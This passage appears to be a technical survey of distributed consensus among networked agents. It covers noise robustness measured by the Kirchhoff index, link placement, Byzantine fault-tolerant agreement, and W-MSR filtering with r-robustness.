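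A vehicle usually can't set its velocity directly. Its motor applies a force, which changes its acceleration, and wind acts on it in the same way. If vehicles respond to their neighbours' relative positions and velocities, each mode behaves like a weight on a spring with a damper. The spring and the damper both have strength λi, so a slow mode has a weak spring and weak damping as well. Its position variance is σ²/(2λi²), and H becomes

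$$H=\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{1}{\lambda_i^2}$$

Squaring the eigenvalues gives slow modes more weight. On eight agents, H is 0.410 for the ring and 0.376 for the star, which reverses their earlier order. The gap between the two graphs with 16 links widens from 1% to 7%. H grows as the cube of the number of agents on a one-dimensional lattice, in direct proportion to it in two dimensions, and as its cube root in three. It stays bounded only in five or more dimensions. A formation of drones that link only to their nearest neighbours in space therefore can't avoid this growth if they measure only relative position and velocity.

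Bamieh and colleagues simulated a line of 100 vehicles with this kind of control. The line slowly stretched and contracted, although the distances between neighbours looked fairly steady. The formulas for a ring of 100 show a similar pattern. With σ = 1, the standard deviation of the gap between neighbours is about 2, while that of each vehicle's deviation from the average is about 26. But the variance of the neighbour gap also grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, so even the distances between neighbours would become unsteady in a long enough line.

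If each vehicle can measure its own velocity against a fixed reference, H grows only as fast as under plain averaging. Air drag has the same effect because it opposes a vehicle's own motion. If each vehicle can also measure its absolute position, H stays bounded in any dimension.

### The best and worst graphs

For a given number of agents, the complete graph has the lowest H and the line has the highest. Among trees, which are connected graphs without loops, the star has the lowest H. Two agents in a tree have only one route between them, so their resistance equals their distance, and distances in a star are short.

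A complete graph of 100 agents needs 4,950 links, so designers usually want the best graph for a given number of links. Yazıcıoğlu and colleagues bound H on any connected undirected graph by two averages:

$$\frac{(n-1)^2}{2\bar d\,n^2}\le H\le\frac{(n-1)\,\bar\delta}{4n}$$

Here d̄ is the average number of links per agent and δ̄ is the average distance between agents. The lower bound holds because the eigenvalues add up to n·d̄, and the reciprocals of positive numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum when the numbers are equal. With eight agents and four links each, the lower bound is 0.096. Both graphs with 16 links have an H within 15% of this bound, so rearranging their links could not lower H much further.

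A network can have many links and still have a high H. Suppose 50 agents are all linked to each other and another 50 form a line attached to one of them. This network has 1,275 links, but its H is 4.24, slightly worse than the 4.17 of a ring with only 100 links. Placing links at random gives a much lower H. Yazıcıoğlu and colleagues show that random graphs in which every agent has k links are typically close to the best possible when n and k are large. Even with four links per agent, H in a very large random graph is about 0.19, compared with a lower bound of 0.125. The two-dimensional lattice and the second-neighbour ring also have four links per agent, but with 4,096 agents, H is 0.36 for the lattice and about 34 for the ring.

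Networks with hubs also resist noise well. Yi, Zhang and Patterson (2018), in *Scale-free Loopy Structure is Resistant to Noise in Consensus Dynamics*, calculated H for real scale-free networks with about 300 to 600,000 nodes. They found that H stayed small at every size and, for most of the networks, was closer to its lower bound than to its upper bound. When nodes control their acceleration, H does grow with network size, but Xu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Coherence Scaling of Noisy Second-Order Scale-Free Consensus Networks*, found that it grew more slowly than the number of nodes in 26 real scale-free networks.

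Yi and colleagues attribute a low H to the combination of hubs and loops, but neither hubs nor short paths guarantee one. Liao, Maama and Aziz-Alaoui (2023), in *Consensus dynamics and coherence in hierarchical small-world networks*, point to the Koch network, an artificial scale-free network with short paths, on which H keeps growing with size. They suggest that a low H depends on a high maximum degree, short paths and high connectivity. The star has a low H and meets the first two conditions, but its vertex connectivity is only 1, so high connectivity can't be necessary.

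Hubs also make a network less tolerant of delay. If every agent acts on values that are τ time units old, averaging converges only when τ is below π/(2λn), where λn is the largest Laplacian eigenvalue. This eigenvalue is at least the largest degree plus one. With 100 agents, the delay must be below 0.39 time units on the ring and 0.016 on the star.

### Noise on the links

So far the noise has acted on the agents themselves, as when wind pushes a drone, but in many networks the errors arise in the messages. If each message carries an independent error of strength σ, an agent with d neighbours receives d errors, so its noise variance is dσ². If every agent has d links, H is then d times as large as before. The star needs a separate sum over its modes because its hub receives seven errors and each outer agent receives only one.

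| Graph | H, noise inside agents | H, independent noise on links |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 0.055 | 0.383 |
| Star | 0.383 | 0.424 |
| Second-neighbour ring | 0.108 | 0.432 |
| Two groups | 0.109 | 0.438 |
| Ring | 0.328 | 0.656 |

The complete graph is still the best of the five, but its lead over the ring shrinks from a factor of six to less than two. The star, which was the worst, now does better than both graphs with 16 links. Under this kind of noise, an extra link can do harm. Joining two outer agents of the star raises H from 0.424 to 0.448, because both agents take in an additional error without becoming more strongly connected to the other six.

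The result changes again if the two agents on a link share a single faulty measurement of the difference between them. One agent then adds the same error that the other subtracts, so the mean no longer drifts. H becomes σ²(n − 1)/(2n) on every connected graph, or 0.4375 for eight agents with σ = 1. A designer therefore needs to know where the noise comes from before choosing a graph by its Kirchhoff index.

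When agents average in steps, they can reduce the effect of link noise by moving less at each step. The step size ε multiplies everything an agent receives, including the errors, so each step adds variance in proportion to ε², while the pull towards agreement is proportional to ε. For small steps, H is therefore roughly proportional to ε.

The usual remedy for noise is to shrink the step size over time, for example 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on. The step sizes must add up to infinity, since otherwise the agents might stop moving before they agree. Their squares must have a finite sum, which limits the total noise. Under these two conditions, the disagreement shrinks to zero on a fixed connected graph, even though the messages stay noisy.

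Shrinking the step size mainly slows convergence. On the ring of eight without noise, the slowest mode falls to 1% of its initial size in about 30 iterations with a constant step size of 1/4, but takes about 8,300 with the shrinking sequence above. The agents also settle on a value slightly different from the starting average. With independent link errors of variance 1, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.27. Information that arrives late has little effect because the step size is tiny by then, so the method suits a single calculation better than tracking a moving target. It does not help against noise inside the agents, because smaller steps weaken the averaging but leave that noise as strong as before.

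### Where to add a link

With noise inside the agents, every new link lowers H, but some links lower it much more than others. To compare them, send one ampere through the existing network from agent p to agent q, and let v_a be the voltage at agent a, measured from the average voltage. A new one-ohm link between p and q then lowers the Kirchhoff index by

$$\frac{n\sum_a v_a^2}{1+R_{pq}}$$

The numerator is large when the current creates voltage differences across the whole network, not only near p and q. Summers, Shames and colleagues (2014), in *Topology Design for Optimal Network Coherence*, use an equivalent formula to score candidate links without solving the whole network again for each one.

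On the ring of eight, adding a chord between opposite agents lowers H from 0.328 to 0.266, a 19% reduction in noise. A chord between agents three places apart lowers it to 0.270, and one between agents two places apart lowers it to 0.284. None of these chords changes the algebraic connectivity, which sets the speed of the slowest mode. The ring has two equally slow modes, and for any chord some mixture of them has equal values at the chord's two ends, so the new link has no effect on that mixture.

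Deng and colleagues show that when the links of a ring have unequal strengths, the best chord depends on the total resistance of the two arcs, so it does not always join agents halfway round the ring from each other. For moderately unequal links, they show that a chord that splits the resistance almost evenly comes close to the greatest possible gain in algebraic connectivity. In their tests on rings of 200 agents with link strengths between 1 and 100, a random chord achieved about 43% of the greatest possible gain, as estimated from the 12 slowest modes. Their best method achieved 99.98%, but an older rule, which joins the agents at the two extremes of the slowest mode, achieved 99.4%.

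The new method is more useful when a designer cares about both speed and noise, because the best chord for speed is often not the best for noise. It found almost the whole range of good compromises while examining only about a tenth of the possible chords.

Finding the best set of several links to add is NP-hard, so designers often use a greedy method, which adds the single best link, recalculates, and repeats. Summers and colleagues argued that this always achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement. Their argument assumes submodularity, which here means that adding other links first never makes a link more helpful. Achterberg and Kooij (2025), in *On the non-submodularity of the problem of adding links*, show that this property doesn't hold in general.

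Adding a link can lower the Kirchhoff index more when another link is already in place. In a ring of 16 agents, adding the link 1–3 lowers the index by 25.5, or by 27.9 if the link 3–5 is already there. The proof by Summers and colleagues wrongly assumes that an inequality between two matrices also holds for their squares, which is true of positive numbers but not of matrices in general.

The greedy method still works well in practice. Bhoite, Dhuli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Graph Augmentation for Robust Network Design via Kirchhoff Index Minimization*, searched small networks for a case where it did badly. In the worst case they report, with 14 nodes and four new links, the best possible improvement was only 1.13 times the greedy method's. This is reassuring for small networks, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will do as well on large ones.

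Bhoite and colleagues also gave each link a cost that rises with its length, and tested their methods on artificial networks, a power grid and a US airport network. With a fixed budget, these costs limited the reduction in resistance and shifted investment towards shorter links. The ring of eight suggests why the best choice is sensitive to cost. If its agents stand on a circle, the three kinds of chord lower the Kirchhoff index by almost the same amount per metre. A modest fixed charge per link therefore makes the long chord the best choice, while a charge that rises more steeply with distance makes the short one best.

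### Resistance to noise and ease of control

An operator may want to steer a network by commanding a few agents, called leaders, while the others keep averaging. In *Trade-off Between Controllability and Robustness in Diffusively Coupled Networks*, Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues (2019) found that the graphs with the lowest Kirchhoff index tend to need many leaders if the operator is to be able to bring the agents to any chosen set of values, whatever the strengths of the links.

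The complete graph is the extreme case. If its links are equally strong, all but one of the agents must be leaders, because any two non-leaders would have the same neighbours and respond identically, so no command could move them apart. On a line, a single leader at one end is enough, because its commands reach the other agents one after another.

| Graph on eight agents | H | Leaders needed |
|---|---|---|
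| Line | 0.656 | 1 |
| Ring | 0.328 | 2 |
| Star | 0.383 | 6 |
| Complete graph | 0.055 | 7 |

Abbas and colleagues compared graphs with the same number of agents and the same diameter, which is the largest distance between any two agents. Among these graphs, the one with the lowest Kirchhoff index is a clique chain, a row of groups in which each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and in the groups next to it. Like the complete graph, clique chains need many leaders because agents in the same group are interchangeable. In simulations, the graphs designed to need few leaders were much less resistant to noise.

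The trade-off applies to the best graphs of each kind, but not to every pair of graphs. For example, the eight-agent star has a higher H than the ring and also needs three times as many leaders, because its outer agents all have the hub as their only neighbour.

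## Exact agreement when some agents lie

Byzantine agents, or liars for short, try to mislead other agents, which does not happen with crashes or noise alone. Plain averaging does not protect against them. Agents can protect themselves by also telling each other what they have heard and comparing the reports before they decide.

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) require each normal agent to end up with a list of all n agents' values. The lists must be identical, and each normal agent's entry must be the value it started with, but a liar's entry can be anything. The normal agents can then apply the same function, such as the average or the median, to their lists and get exactly the same result without needing to find out who lied.

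The classical theorem assumes that at most f of the n agents are Byzantine and that nobody knows which. Links work both ways and deliver every message unaltered, and the receiver knows which neighbour sent it. The agents work in synchronous rounds, so a normal agent notices when an expected message is missing. Messages carry no signatures, so an agent that passes one on can change it without leaving a trace. Under these premises, exact agreement is possible if and only if

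$$n\ge 3f+1\quad\text{and}\quad\kappa\ge 2f+1$$

Pease and colleagues proved the first condition for complete graphs. *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981) added the second and extended the result to every undirected graph. The premise about rounds is essential because, if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, no deterministic method can guarantee agreement, even when the only possible failure is a single crash.

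### Three agents and four

Pease and colleagues showed that three computers cannot tolerate one faulty one, contrary to what people had generally assumed. Suppose agent 3 tells agent 1 that its value is 0 and tells agent 2 that its value is 1. Agents 1 and 2 then tell each other what agent 3 said. Agent 1 would have heard the same messages if agent 3 were honest and agent 2 were lying, and in that case it would have to record 0, so it records 0. By the same reasoning agent 2 records 1, and the two lists differ. Further rounds do not help, because agent 3 can keep making both claims indefinitely.

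With a fourth agent, two rounds are enough. In the first round the agents exchange their values, and in the second they pass on what they heard. Each normal agent then has three reports of every other agent's value, one direct and two relayed. It records the value that appears in at least two reports, or a blank if all three differ.

Suppose agent 4 is the liar and sends 5, 5 and 9 to agents 1, 2 and 3. After the second round, all three hold the reports 5, 5 and 9, so they all record 5. If agent 4 instead sends 5, 7 and 9, they all record a blank. Agent 4 can also misreport agent 1's value to agent 2, but agent 2 still gets the right value from agents 1 and 3. A nested version of this procedure tolerates f liars in f + 1 rounds if n ≥ 3f + 1. Dolev and Strong prove in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* that no method can guarantee agreement in fewer rounds.

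The three-agent case also rules out every larger network with n ≤ 3f. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which gave Byzantine agents their name, gives a proof by contradiction. If a method worked for such a network, three agents could run it by each simulating about a third of the network's agents, at most f each. If one of the three lied, at most f simulated agents would lie, and the method would still reach agreement. The three agents could therefore agree despite one liar, which is impossible.

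Approximate agreement is subject to the same limit. Suppose three agents had a method that always brought the normal ones within 10 minutes of each other on a time of day. A sender could then send 1:00 to mean yes and 2:00 to mean no. A receiver that ends up at 1:10 or earlier decides yes, and one at 1:50 or later decides no. A receiver in between adopts the other receiver's decision, or chooses no if both are undecided. Two normal receivers can't be 40 minutes apart, so they never start with opposite decisions, and they end in exact agreement. Since exact agreement is impossible here, Lamport and colleagues conclude that the approximate method can't exist either.

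### Voting over separate routes

When two agents have no direct link, other agents have to carry their messages, and some of those agents may lie. If κ ≥ 2f + 1, the sender can send a copy along each of 2f + 1 disjoint paths, which exist by Menger's theorem. At least f + 1 copies arrive intact, and the receiver takes the majority value. In the "two groups" graph, agent 1 can send a value to agent 6 through agent 5, through agent 2, and through agents 3 and 7. If agent 5 changes its copy, agent 6 still receives two intact copies and takes their value.

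Every pair of normal agents can now communicate as if over a reliable private link, so the normal agents can run the procedure for a complete graph. A lying sender may send different values along different paths, but this gives it no new power, since it could already send different values to different agents in a complete graph.

To see why 2f paths are too few, suppose that removing some 2f agents would separate agent x from agent y. Split these agents into two groups of f, U and W. In one situation, x has the value 0 and the agents in W lie, behaving exactly as they would if x had the value 1. In a second situation, x has the value 1 and the agents in U lie, behaving exactly as they would if x had the value 0. Agent y receives the same messages in both situations, because everything it learns about x comes through U or W. But it must record 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so no method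 can work.

On the ring of eight, agents 3 and 7 separate agent 1 from agent 5. Agent 5 may receive one value for agent 1 from one side and a different value from the other. It cannot tell which is correct, even if it knows that the liar is either agent 3 or agent 7.

The ring and the star therefore tolerate no liars. Both graphs with 16 links have κ = 4 and tolerate one liar, although eight agents would be enough to tolerate two. The complete graph's κ of 7 would allow three liars, but n = 8 allows only two.

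The connectivity condition requires many links in large networks, because κ can't exceed the smallest number of links that any agent has. A network of 1,000 agents that has to tolerate ten liars needs at least 21 links per agent, or 10,500 in all. With four links per agent, it can guarantee agreement against only one liar, however many agents it has. Dwork, Peleg and colleagues (1986), in *Fault Tolerance in Networks of Bounded Degree*, call Dolev's theorem a "damning result" for distributed computing. They study a weaker goal that lets a few normal agents be left out of the agreement.

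### Broadcast links

On broadcast links every neighbour hears the same message, so the liars are malicious agents in the sense used earlier. Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya (2019), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, also ask for less than a full list. Each agent starts with 0 or 1, and the normal agents must settle on a common value that at least one of them started with. Khan and colleagues prove that this is possible if and only if κ ≥ ⌊3f/2⌋ + 1 and every agent has at least 2f links. (The brackets mean rounding down.)

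Without broadcast, even this weaker goal requires κ ≥ 2f + 1. A short proof uses a method from *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986). Suppose some procedure worked on a ring of four agents with one liar. We copy each agent and join all eight in a single ring, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 1′, 2′, 3′, 4′. The originals start with 0 and the copies with 1. Each agent's neighbours have the same names as in the original ring, so it follows the procedure as usual.

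Agents 1, 2 and 3 all start with 0. The messages they receive from outside could all come from a single lying agent 4, so they must settle on 0. In the same way, 1′, 2′ and 3′ must settle on 1. But agents 3, 4 and 1′ could also be three normal agents on a ring of four where agent 2 is the liar, so 3 and 1′ must agree, which contradicts their having settled on 0 and 1. In each case the liar has to send its two neighbours different messages, which broadcast links prevent.

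Khan and colleagues illustrate what agents gain from overhearing with a ring of five agents, one of which is a liar. Agent 1 sends a message to agent 4 by both routes, 1–2–3–4 and 1–5–4. If the two copies match, agent 4 can trust them. If agent 3 changes its copy, agent 2 overhears the change and reports it to agent 1. Agent 1 can't tell whether agent 3 altered the message or agent 2 is lying about it, but one of them must be the liar, so agent 5 is honest. From then on, agent 1 can trust whatever agent 4 sends it through agent 5. Reliable communication in one direction between each pair is enough for the agents to settle on a common value.

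Under these conditions, the ring of eight tolerates one liar, both graphs with 16 links tolerate two, and the complete graph tolerates three. The star still tolerates none because its outer agents have only one link each.

Shared hardware does not always deliver true broadcast. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty unit can put a marginal signal on a wire, which some computers read as 0 and others as 1. Khan and colleagues partly address this problem with a mixed model in which some liars can send different messages to different neighbours.

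### Signed messages

A digital signature is a code that only its owner can produce and anyone can check. A liar can still sign two different values of its own or refuse to pass on a message, but it can't alter what a normal agent said. Signatures therefore solve the three-agent problem. If agent 3 signs both 0 and 1, agents 1 and 2 show each other the two signatures, see that agent 3 lied, and both record a blank.

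With more liars, agents must guard against a value that reaches only some of them at the last moment. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, describes a protocol that it credits to Dolev and Strong. Agents add their signatures to a value as they pass it on, and the exchange lasts f + 1 rounds. A value that arrives in the last round must carry f + 1 signatures, so at least one belongs to a normal agent, which has already sent the value to everyone else. All normal agents therefore finish with the same set of signed values, whatever the number of liars.

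If agents sign their messages, an incomplete graph needs only the connectivity required to tolerate crashes. Lamport and colleagues show that the normal agents only have to remain connected to each other, which κ ≥ f + 1 guarantees. Their method takes f + d rounds, where d is the largest distance between two normal agents along paths of normal agents. With one liar on the ring of eight, the normal agents form a line of seven with d = 6, so agreement takes seven rounds, compared with two on the complete graph.

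The table gives the largest number of liars that each graph is certain to tolerate.

| Graph | κ | Private links, no signatures | Broadcast links, no signatures | Signed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two groups | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second-neighbour ring | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Complete graph | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

With the 6 liars allowed in the last row, the two normal agents would still agree on the list, but the liars would have supplied most of its entries and could decide a majority vote over it. For the vote to be safe, normal agents must outnumber liars, which requires n ≥ 2f + 1 and allows at most three liars among eight agents. An attacker who copies a normal agent's key can also forge its signature, and that agent then counts as one of the f liars.

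### One-way links

When links are directed, some agents may hear others without being heard. Agents may then be unable to obtain a full list, so the usual goal is again a common value that some normal agent started with. κ is no longer the right measure. For example, four agents with links between every pair can agree despite one liar, and a fifth agent that listens to only three of them can then take the majority of their values. This works even though no agent hears the fifth, which means the graph isn't strongly connected.

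When links are private and one-way, exact agreement is possible if and only if the graph meets a condition for every way of setting aside up to f suspects and dividing the other agents into groups L, C and R, where only C may be empty. Either L must receive links from at least f + 1 different agents in C and R combined, or R must receive links from at least f + 1 different agents in L and C combined. Otherwise, L and R could each dismiss the few outside agents they hear from as liars and settle on different values.

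For one-way broadcast links, *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Arbitrary Directed Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for exact agreement. The method used to prove sufficiency takes exponentially many rounds, and the paper leaves open whether the condition can be checked efficiently on a given graph.

### Recovering the values from an averaging process

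Control theorists also arrived at the number 2f + 1, using a model in which agents only average with their neighbours instead of relaying reports. Each agent works out everyone's starting value from the sequence of numbers it sees.

The line of three agents from the first section shows the idea. Agent 1 starts at 2 and sees agent 2 go from 4 to 5.5 in one step. With ε = 0.25, the rule gives

$$5.5=4+0.25\,(2-4)+0.25\,(x_3-4)$$

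so agent 1 can tell that agent 3 started at 12, although the two have no link. But if agent 2 is malicious and moves to 6.5 instead, agent 1 will conclude that agent 3 started at 16.

Sundaram and Hadjicostis, in *Distributed Function Calculation via Linear Iterations in the Presence of Malicious Agents*, treat a lie as an unknown number that a malicious agent adds to its own update. The whole network then follows

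$$x(k+1)=Px(k)+\sum_{j\in F}u_j(k)\,e_j$$

Here P contains the averaging weights, F is the set of malicious agents, u_j(k) is whatever agent j adds at step k, and e_j is a list with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Agent i records its own value and its neighbours' values at every step. It then tries each possible set of f suspects and looks for starting values that would reproduce its record if only those suspects had added anything.

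Suppose two explanations with different starting values and different suspects fit the same record. Because the rule is linear, agent i can subtract one from the other. The result is a run of the network in which at most 2f agents add anything, some agent starts at a nonzero value, and agent i sees only zeros. If 2f + 1 separate paths lead from that agent to agent i, at least one avoids all the other suspects, and the nonzero value should reach agent i along it. So the two explanations can't both fit unless the weights happen to make the effects cancel, which almost any choice of weights avoids.

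*Distributed function calculation via linear iterative strategies* (2011) gives the full result. With broadcast links and κ ≥ 2f + 1, every normal agent can recover all the starting values, and hence compute any function of them, after at most n steps. With κ = 2f the guarantee fails, and *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (2010) cites an explicit policy by which f malicious agents can keep some agents from computing their desired function.

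Khan and colleagues need only ⌊3f/2⌋ + 1 with the same kind of links because their agents have to agree on a value, not learn each other's values. On the ring of eight, a single malicious agent can keep agent 5 from learning agent 1's value, since the argument with the halves U and W works even if every liar sends all its neighbours the same thing. But it can't keep the normal agents from settling on a common 0 or 1. Robots that only have to choose between two plans can therefore use fewer links than sensors that need the true average of their readings.

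### Routes, histories and computation

These guarantees require far more work than averaging. The nested procedure of Lamport and colleagues sends (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages in its last round alone to spread one agent's value through a complete graph. That is 6 messages for four agents and one liar, but about two quadrillion for 31 agents and ten liars. Dolev and Strong reduced the number of messages to a polynomial in n, with or without signatures. Decentralized Thoughts describes a signed protocol in which the number of words sent grows only as n²f.

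Most of the methods for incomplete graphs also assume that every agent knows the whole graph. Khan and colleagues' general method runs one phase for every possible set of up to f liars, and in each phase the agents choose routes that avoid that set. For 100 agents and ten liars, that is about 19 trillion phases. Their more efficient method works when κ ≥ 2f, which includes every network that meets their conditions for one or two liars.

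Dolev's theorem holds even if the agents don't know the graph, as long as each knows its neighbours and the names of all the members. The agents send every message along every possible route, and each agent adds the name of the neighbour it got the message from before passing it on. A liar can invent the earlier part of a route, but the next normal agent always adds the liar's name. So f liars can produce at most f false copies whose routes share no agent, and a receiver can trust a value once it has f + 1 copies of it from routes that share no agent.

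The drawback is the number of copies. In a complete graph of eight agents, 1,957 different routes lead from one agent to another, and with twelve agents there are nearly ten million. The agents could instead map the network first. Nesterenko and Tixeuil show that, when some agents lie, all normal agents can be sure of learning the graph only if κ is more than twice the number of liars, the same threshold as before.

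Recovery by averaging keeps messages short but requires more of each agent. According to *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011), every normal agent needs full knowledge of the network, a lot of computing power and a lot of storage. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012) likewise notes that the method requires a longer history of past values than simple iterative rules do. Testing every set of ten suspects among 100 agents would mean checking about 17 trillion cases, and any change in the links would require new calculations. Liao and colleagues consider it impractical to identify every attacker in a large network, and prefer rules by which each agent discards suspicious values from its neighbours.

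## r-robustness and the local filtering of extreme values

The Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced rule, or W-MSR, protects agents from malicious neighbours without requiring them to know the network's structure, store past values or relay messages. At each step, an agent ignores the most extreme values among its neighbours and averages the rest. Computer scientists used this idea in the 1980s for networks where every agent communicates with every other. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* introduced W-MSR for incomplete graphs. It also introduced a new graph measure, r-robustness, because high connectivity does not guarantee that the rule works.

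### How W-MSR works

Every agent has to assume that at most F of its neighbours are bad. In the version LeBlanc and colleagues analyse, each normal agent repeats three steps.

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
3. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

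If K_i(k) is the set of neighbours whose values agent i keeps at step k, the update is

$$x_i(k+1)=\sum_{j\in K_i(k)\cup\{i\}}w_{ij}(k)\,x_j(k)$$

The weights add up to 1, and each is always at least α, a fixed positive number. The examples below use equal weights.

Suppose F = 1 and an agent with the value 5 receives 4, 6, 7 and 90 from its neighbours. It discards 90 and 4 and moves to 6, the average of 5, 6 and 7. If its own value is 3 instead, no neighbour has a lower value, so it discards only 90 and moves to 5, the average of 3, 4, 6 and 7.

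Some papers use a simpler rule in which an agent always drops the F largest and F smallest of its neighbours' values, whatever its own value. The agent at 3 would then drop both 90 and 4 and move to 5.33. The difference is usually small, but with F = 1 an agent with only two neighbours would drop both values and never move. Under LeBlanc and colleagues' version, it keeps one of them whenever both lie on the same side of its own value.

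If at most F of its neighbours are bad, a normal agent's next value stays within the range of the normal agents' current values. Suppose the agent kept a value above that range from a bad neighbour. It must then have discarded F other values at least as high, which also came from bad neighbours because they lie above the normal range. That makes F + 1 bad neighbours, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for low values. This guarantee holds on every graph, but whether the normal agents ever agree depends on the graph.

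An agent could instead ignore every value that differs from its own by more than a fixed amount. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* points out that a malicious agent can then wait until the others have nearly agreed, keep its value just within the permitted distance of theirs, and slowly pull them wherever it wants.

### Same connectivity, different outcomes

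The two eight-agent graphs with 16 links both have κ = 4, and their steady-state disagreement under noise differs by only about 1%, but they behave very differently under filtering.

In the "two groups" graph with F = 1, suppose agents 1 to 4 start at 0, agents 5 to 8 start at 1, and every agent reports its value truthfully. Agent 1 receives three 0s from its own group and a single 1 from agent 5. It discards the 1 and stays at 0. Every other agent likewise discards the only value it receives from the other group, so no agent's value ever changes.

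In the second-neighbour ring with the same starting values, agent 4 receives 0 from agents 2 and 3 and 1 from agents 5 and 6. It can discard only one of the 1s, so it averages the other with three 0s, including its own, and moves to 0.25. Agent 3 receives only one 1, discards it and stays at 0, but at the next step it begins to move toward agent 4's value.

| Step | Agents 2 and 3 | Agents 1 and 4 | Agents 5 and 8 | Agents 6 and 7 |
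|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.229 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.771 |
| 4 | 0.302 | 0.410 | 0.590 | 0.698 |

All eight agents approach 0.5, and the gap between the groups eventually shrinks by about 27% per step.

κ fails to predict this because it counts routes between groups without regard to where they arrive. The "two groups" graph has four separate links between its halves, but each one ends at a different agent. An agent that relays messages can combine what arrives over all four. An agent that filters sees only its own neighbours, and one outside neighbour looks exactly like one liar.

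The same deadlock can occur in a much larger network. If 1,000 agents form two groups of 500, with each agent linked to one in the other group, κ is 500 and the same starting values still cause a deadlock. LeBlanc and colleagues also give each agent F neighbours in the other group instead of one. With eight agents and F = 2, this raises κ to 5, but every agent then discards the values from both of those neighbours, so the deadlock remains.

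### Reachable sets and r-robustness

To break the deadlock, at least one agent in one of the groups must receive more outside values than it can discard. A group of agents is r-reachable if at least one member has r or more neighbours outside the group. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups that share no members, at least one group is r-reachable, even when the two groups together don't include every agent.

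The "two groups" graph is 1-robust because it is connected. It is not 2-robust, because agents 1 to 4 and agents 5 to 8 form two separate groups in which each agent has only one neighbour outside its own group.

The second-neighbour ring is 2-robust. To prove this, we look for groups that are not 2-reachable, meaning that every member has at most one neighbour outside. Suppose agent 8 is outside such a group and agent 1 is inside. Agent 1's other neighbours, 7, 2 and 3, must then be inside. Agents 2 and 7 also have 8 as a neighbour, so their remaining neighbours, 4, 5 and 6, must be inside too. The group therefore contains everyone except agent 8.

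By symmetry, a group that isn't 2-reachable must contain at least seven of the eight agents. Two separate groups can't both be that large, so at least one of them is 2-reachable. The ring isn't 3-robust, because no agent in the groups 1–4 and 5–8 has more than two neighbours outside its own group.

The complete graph on eight agents has the highest possible value, r = 4. If we split eight agents into two groups of four, no agent can have more than four neighbours outside its own group. In general, no graph on n agents is more than ⌈n/2⌉-robust, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The ring and the star both have r = 1.

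r-robustness also has a meaning for crashes. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, in *A Notion of Robustness in Complex Networks*, prove that an r-robust graph stays connected after the removal of any set that includes at most r − 1 neighbours of each remaining agent. In a large network, such a set can have far more than r − 1 members. An r-robust graph also has κ ≥ r, but a higher κ doesn't imply a higher r. LeBlanc and colleagues compare two graphs, one with κ = 5 that is only 2-robust and another with κ = 3 that is 3-robust.

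### Why a second number is needed

If the only agent in a group that receives enough outside values is malicious, the rest of the group may never agree with the agents outside it. LeBlanc and colleagues draw a 3-robust graph with two groups, in which only one agent per group has three neighbours outside its own group. Suppose F = 2 and these two agents are malicious and hold their starting values. The other agents have at most two outside neighbours each, so they discard all outside values and the two groups never agree.

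(r, s)-robustness therefore also counts how many agents are well placed. For any two separate non-empty groups, at least one of the following must be true:

- Every agent in one of the groups has at least r neighbours outside that group.
- In the two groups together, at least s agents have r or more neighbours outside their own group.

When s = 1, this is the same as r-robustness. The first option is for very small groups. A group with one member can't contain two well-placed agents, but it still meets the condition if that member is well placed.

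The second-neighbour ring is (2,2)-robust. If both groups are 2-reachable, each contains at least one agent with two or more neighbours outside its group, giving the required total of two. If one group isn't 2-reachable, it has at least seven members, as shown above, so the other group is a single agent. All four of that agent's neighbours are outside its group, which satisfies the first option.

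Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, cite the result that an (r + s − 1)-robust graph is also (r, s)-robust, provided that r + s − 1 is at most ⌈n/2⌉. Within that limit, a (2F + 1)-robust graph is therefore (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. The converse is false, since the second-neighbour ring is (2, 2)-robust but not 3-robust.

### When the agents are certain to agree

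The theorems below apply to a fixed graph on which all agents update at the same time and use W-MSR with parameter F. "Agree" means that the normal agents converge to a common value within the range of their starting values.

| Bad agents | The graph must be | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | (F + 1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient |
| At most F malicious in total | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient |
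| At most F malicious neighbours per normal agent | (2F + 1)-robust | Sufficient; (F + 1)-robustness is necessary |
| Byzantine, under either bound | (F + 1)-robust after removing the Byzantine agents | Necessary and sufficient |

Zhang and colleagues state the result for networks without bad agents. They describe a simpler rule that always drops the F highest and F lowest neighbour values, but the theorem needs LeBlanc and colleagues' version. For example, a graph of four agents that are all linked to each other, plus two more that are each linked to two of the four, is 2-robust. With F = 1, the simpler rule drops both neighbours' values for each added agent, so the two added agents never change their values and never agree if they start with different ones.

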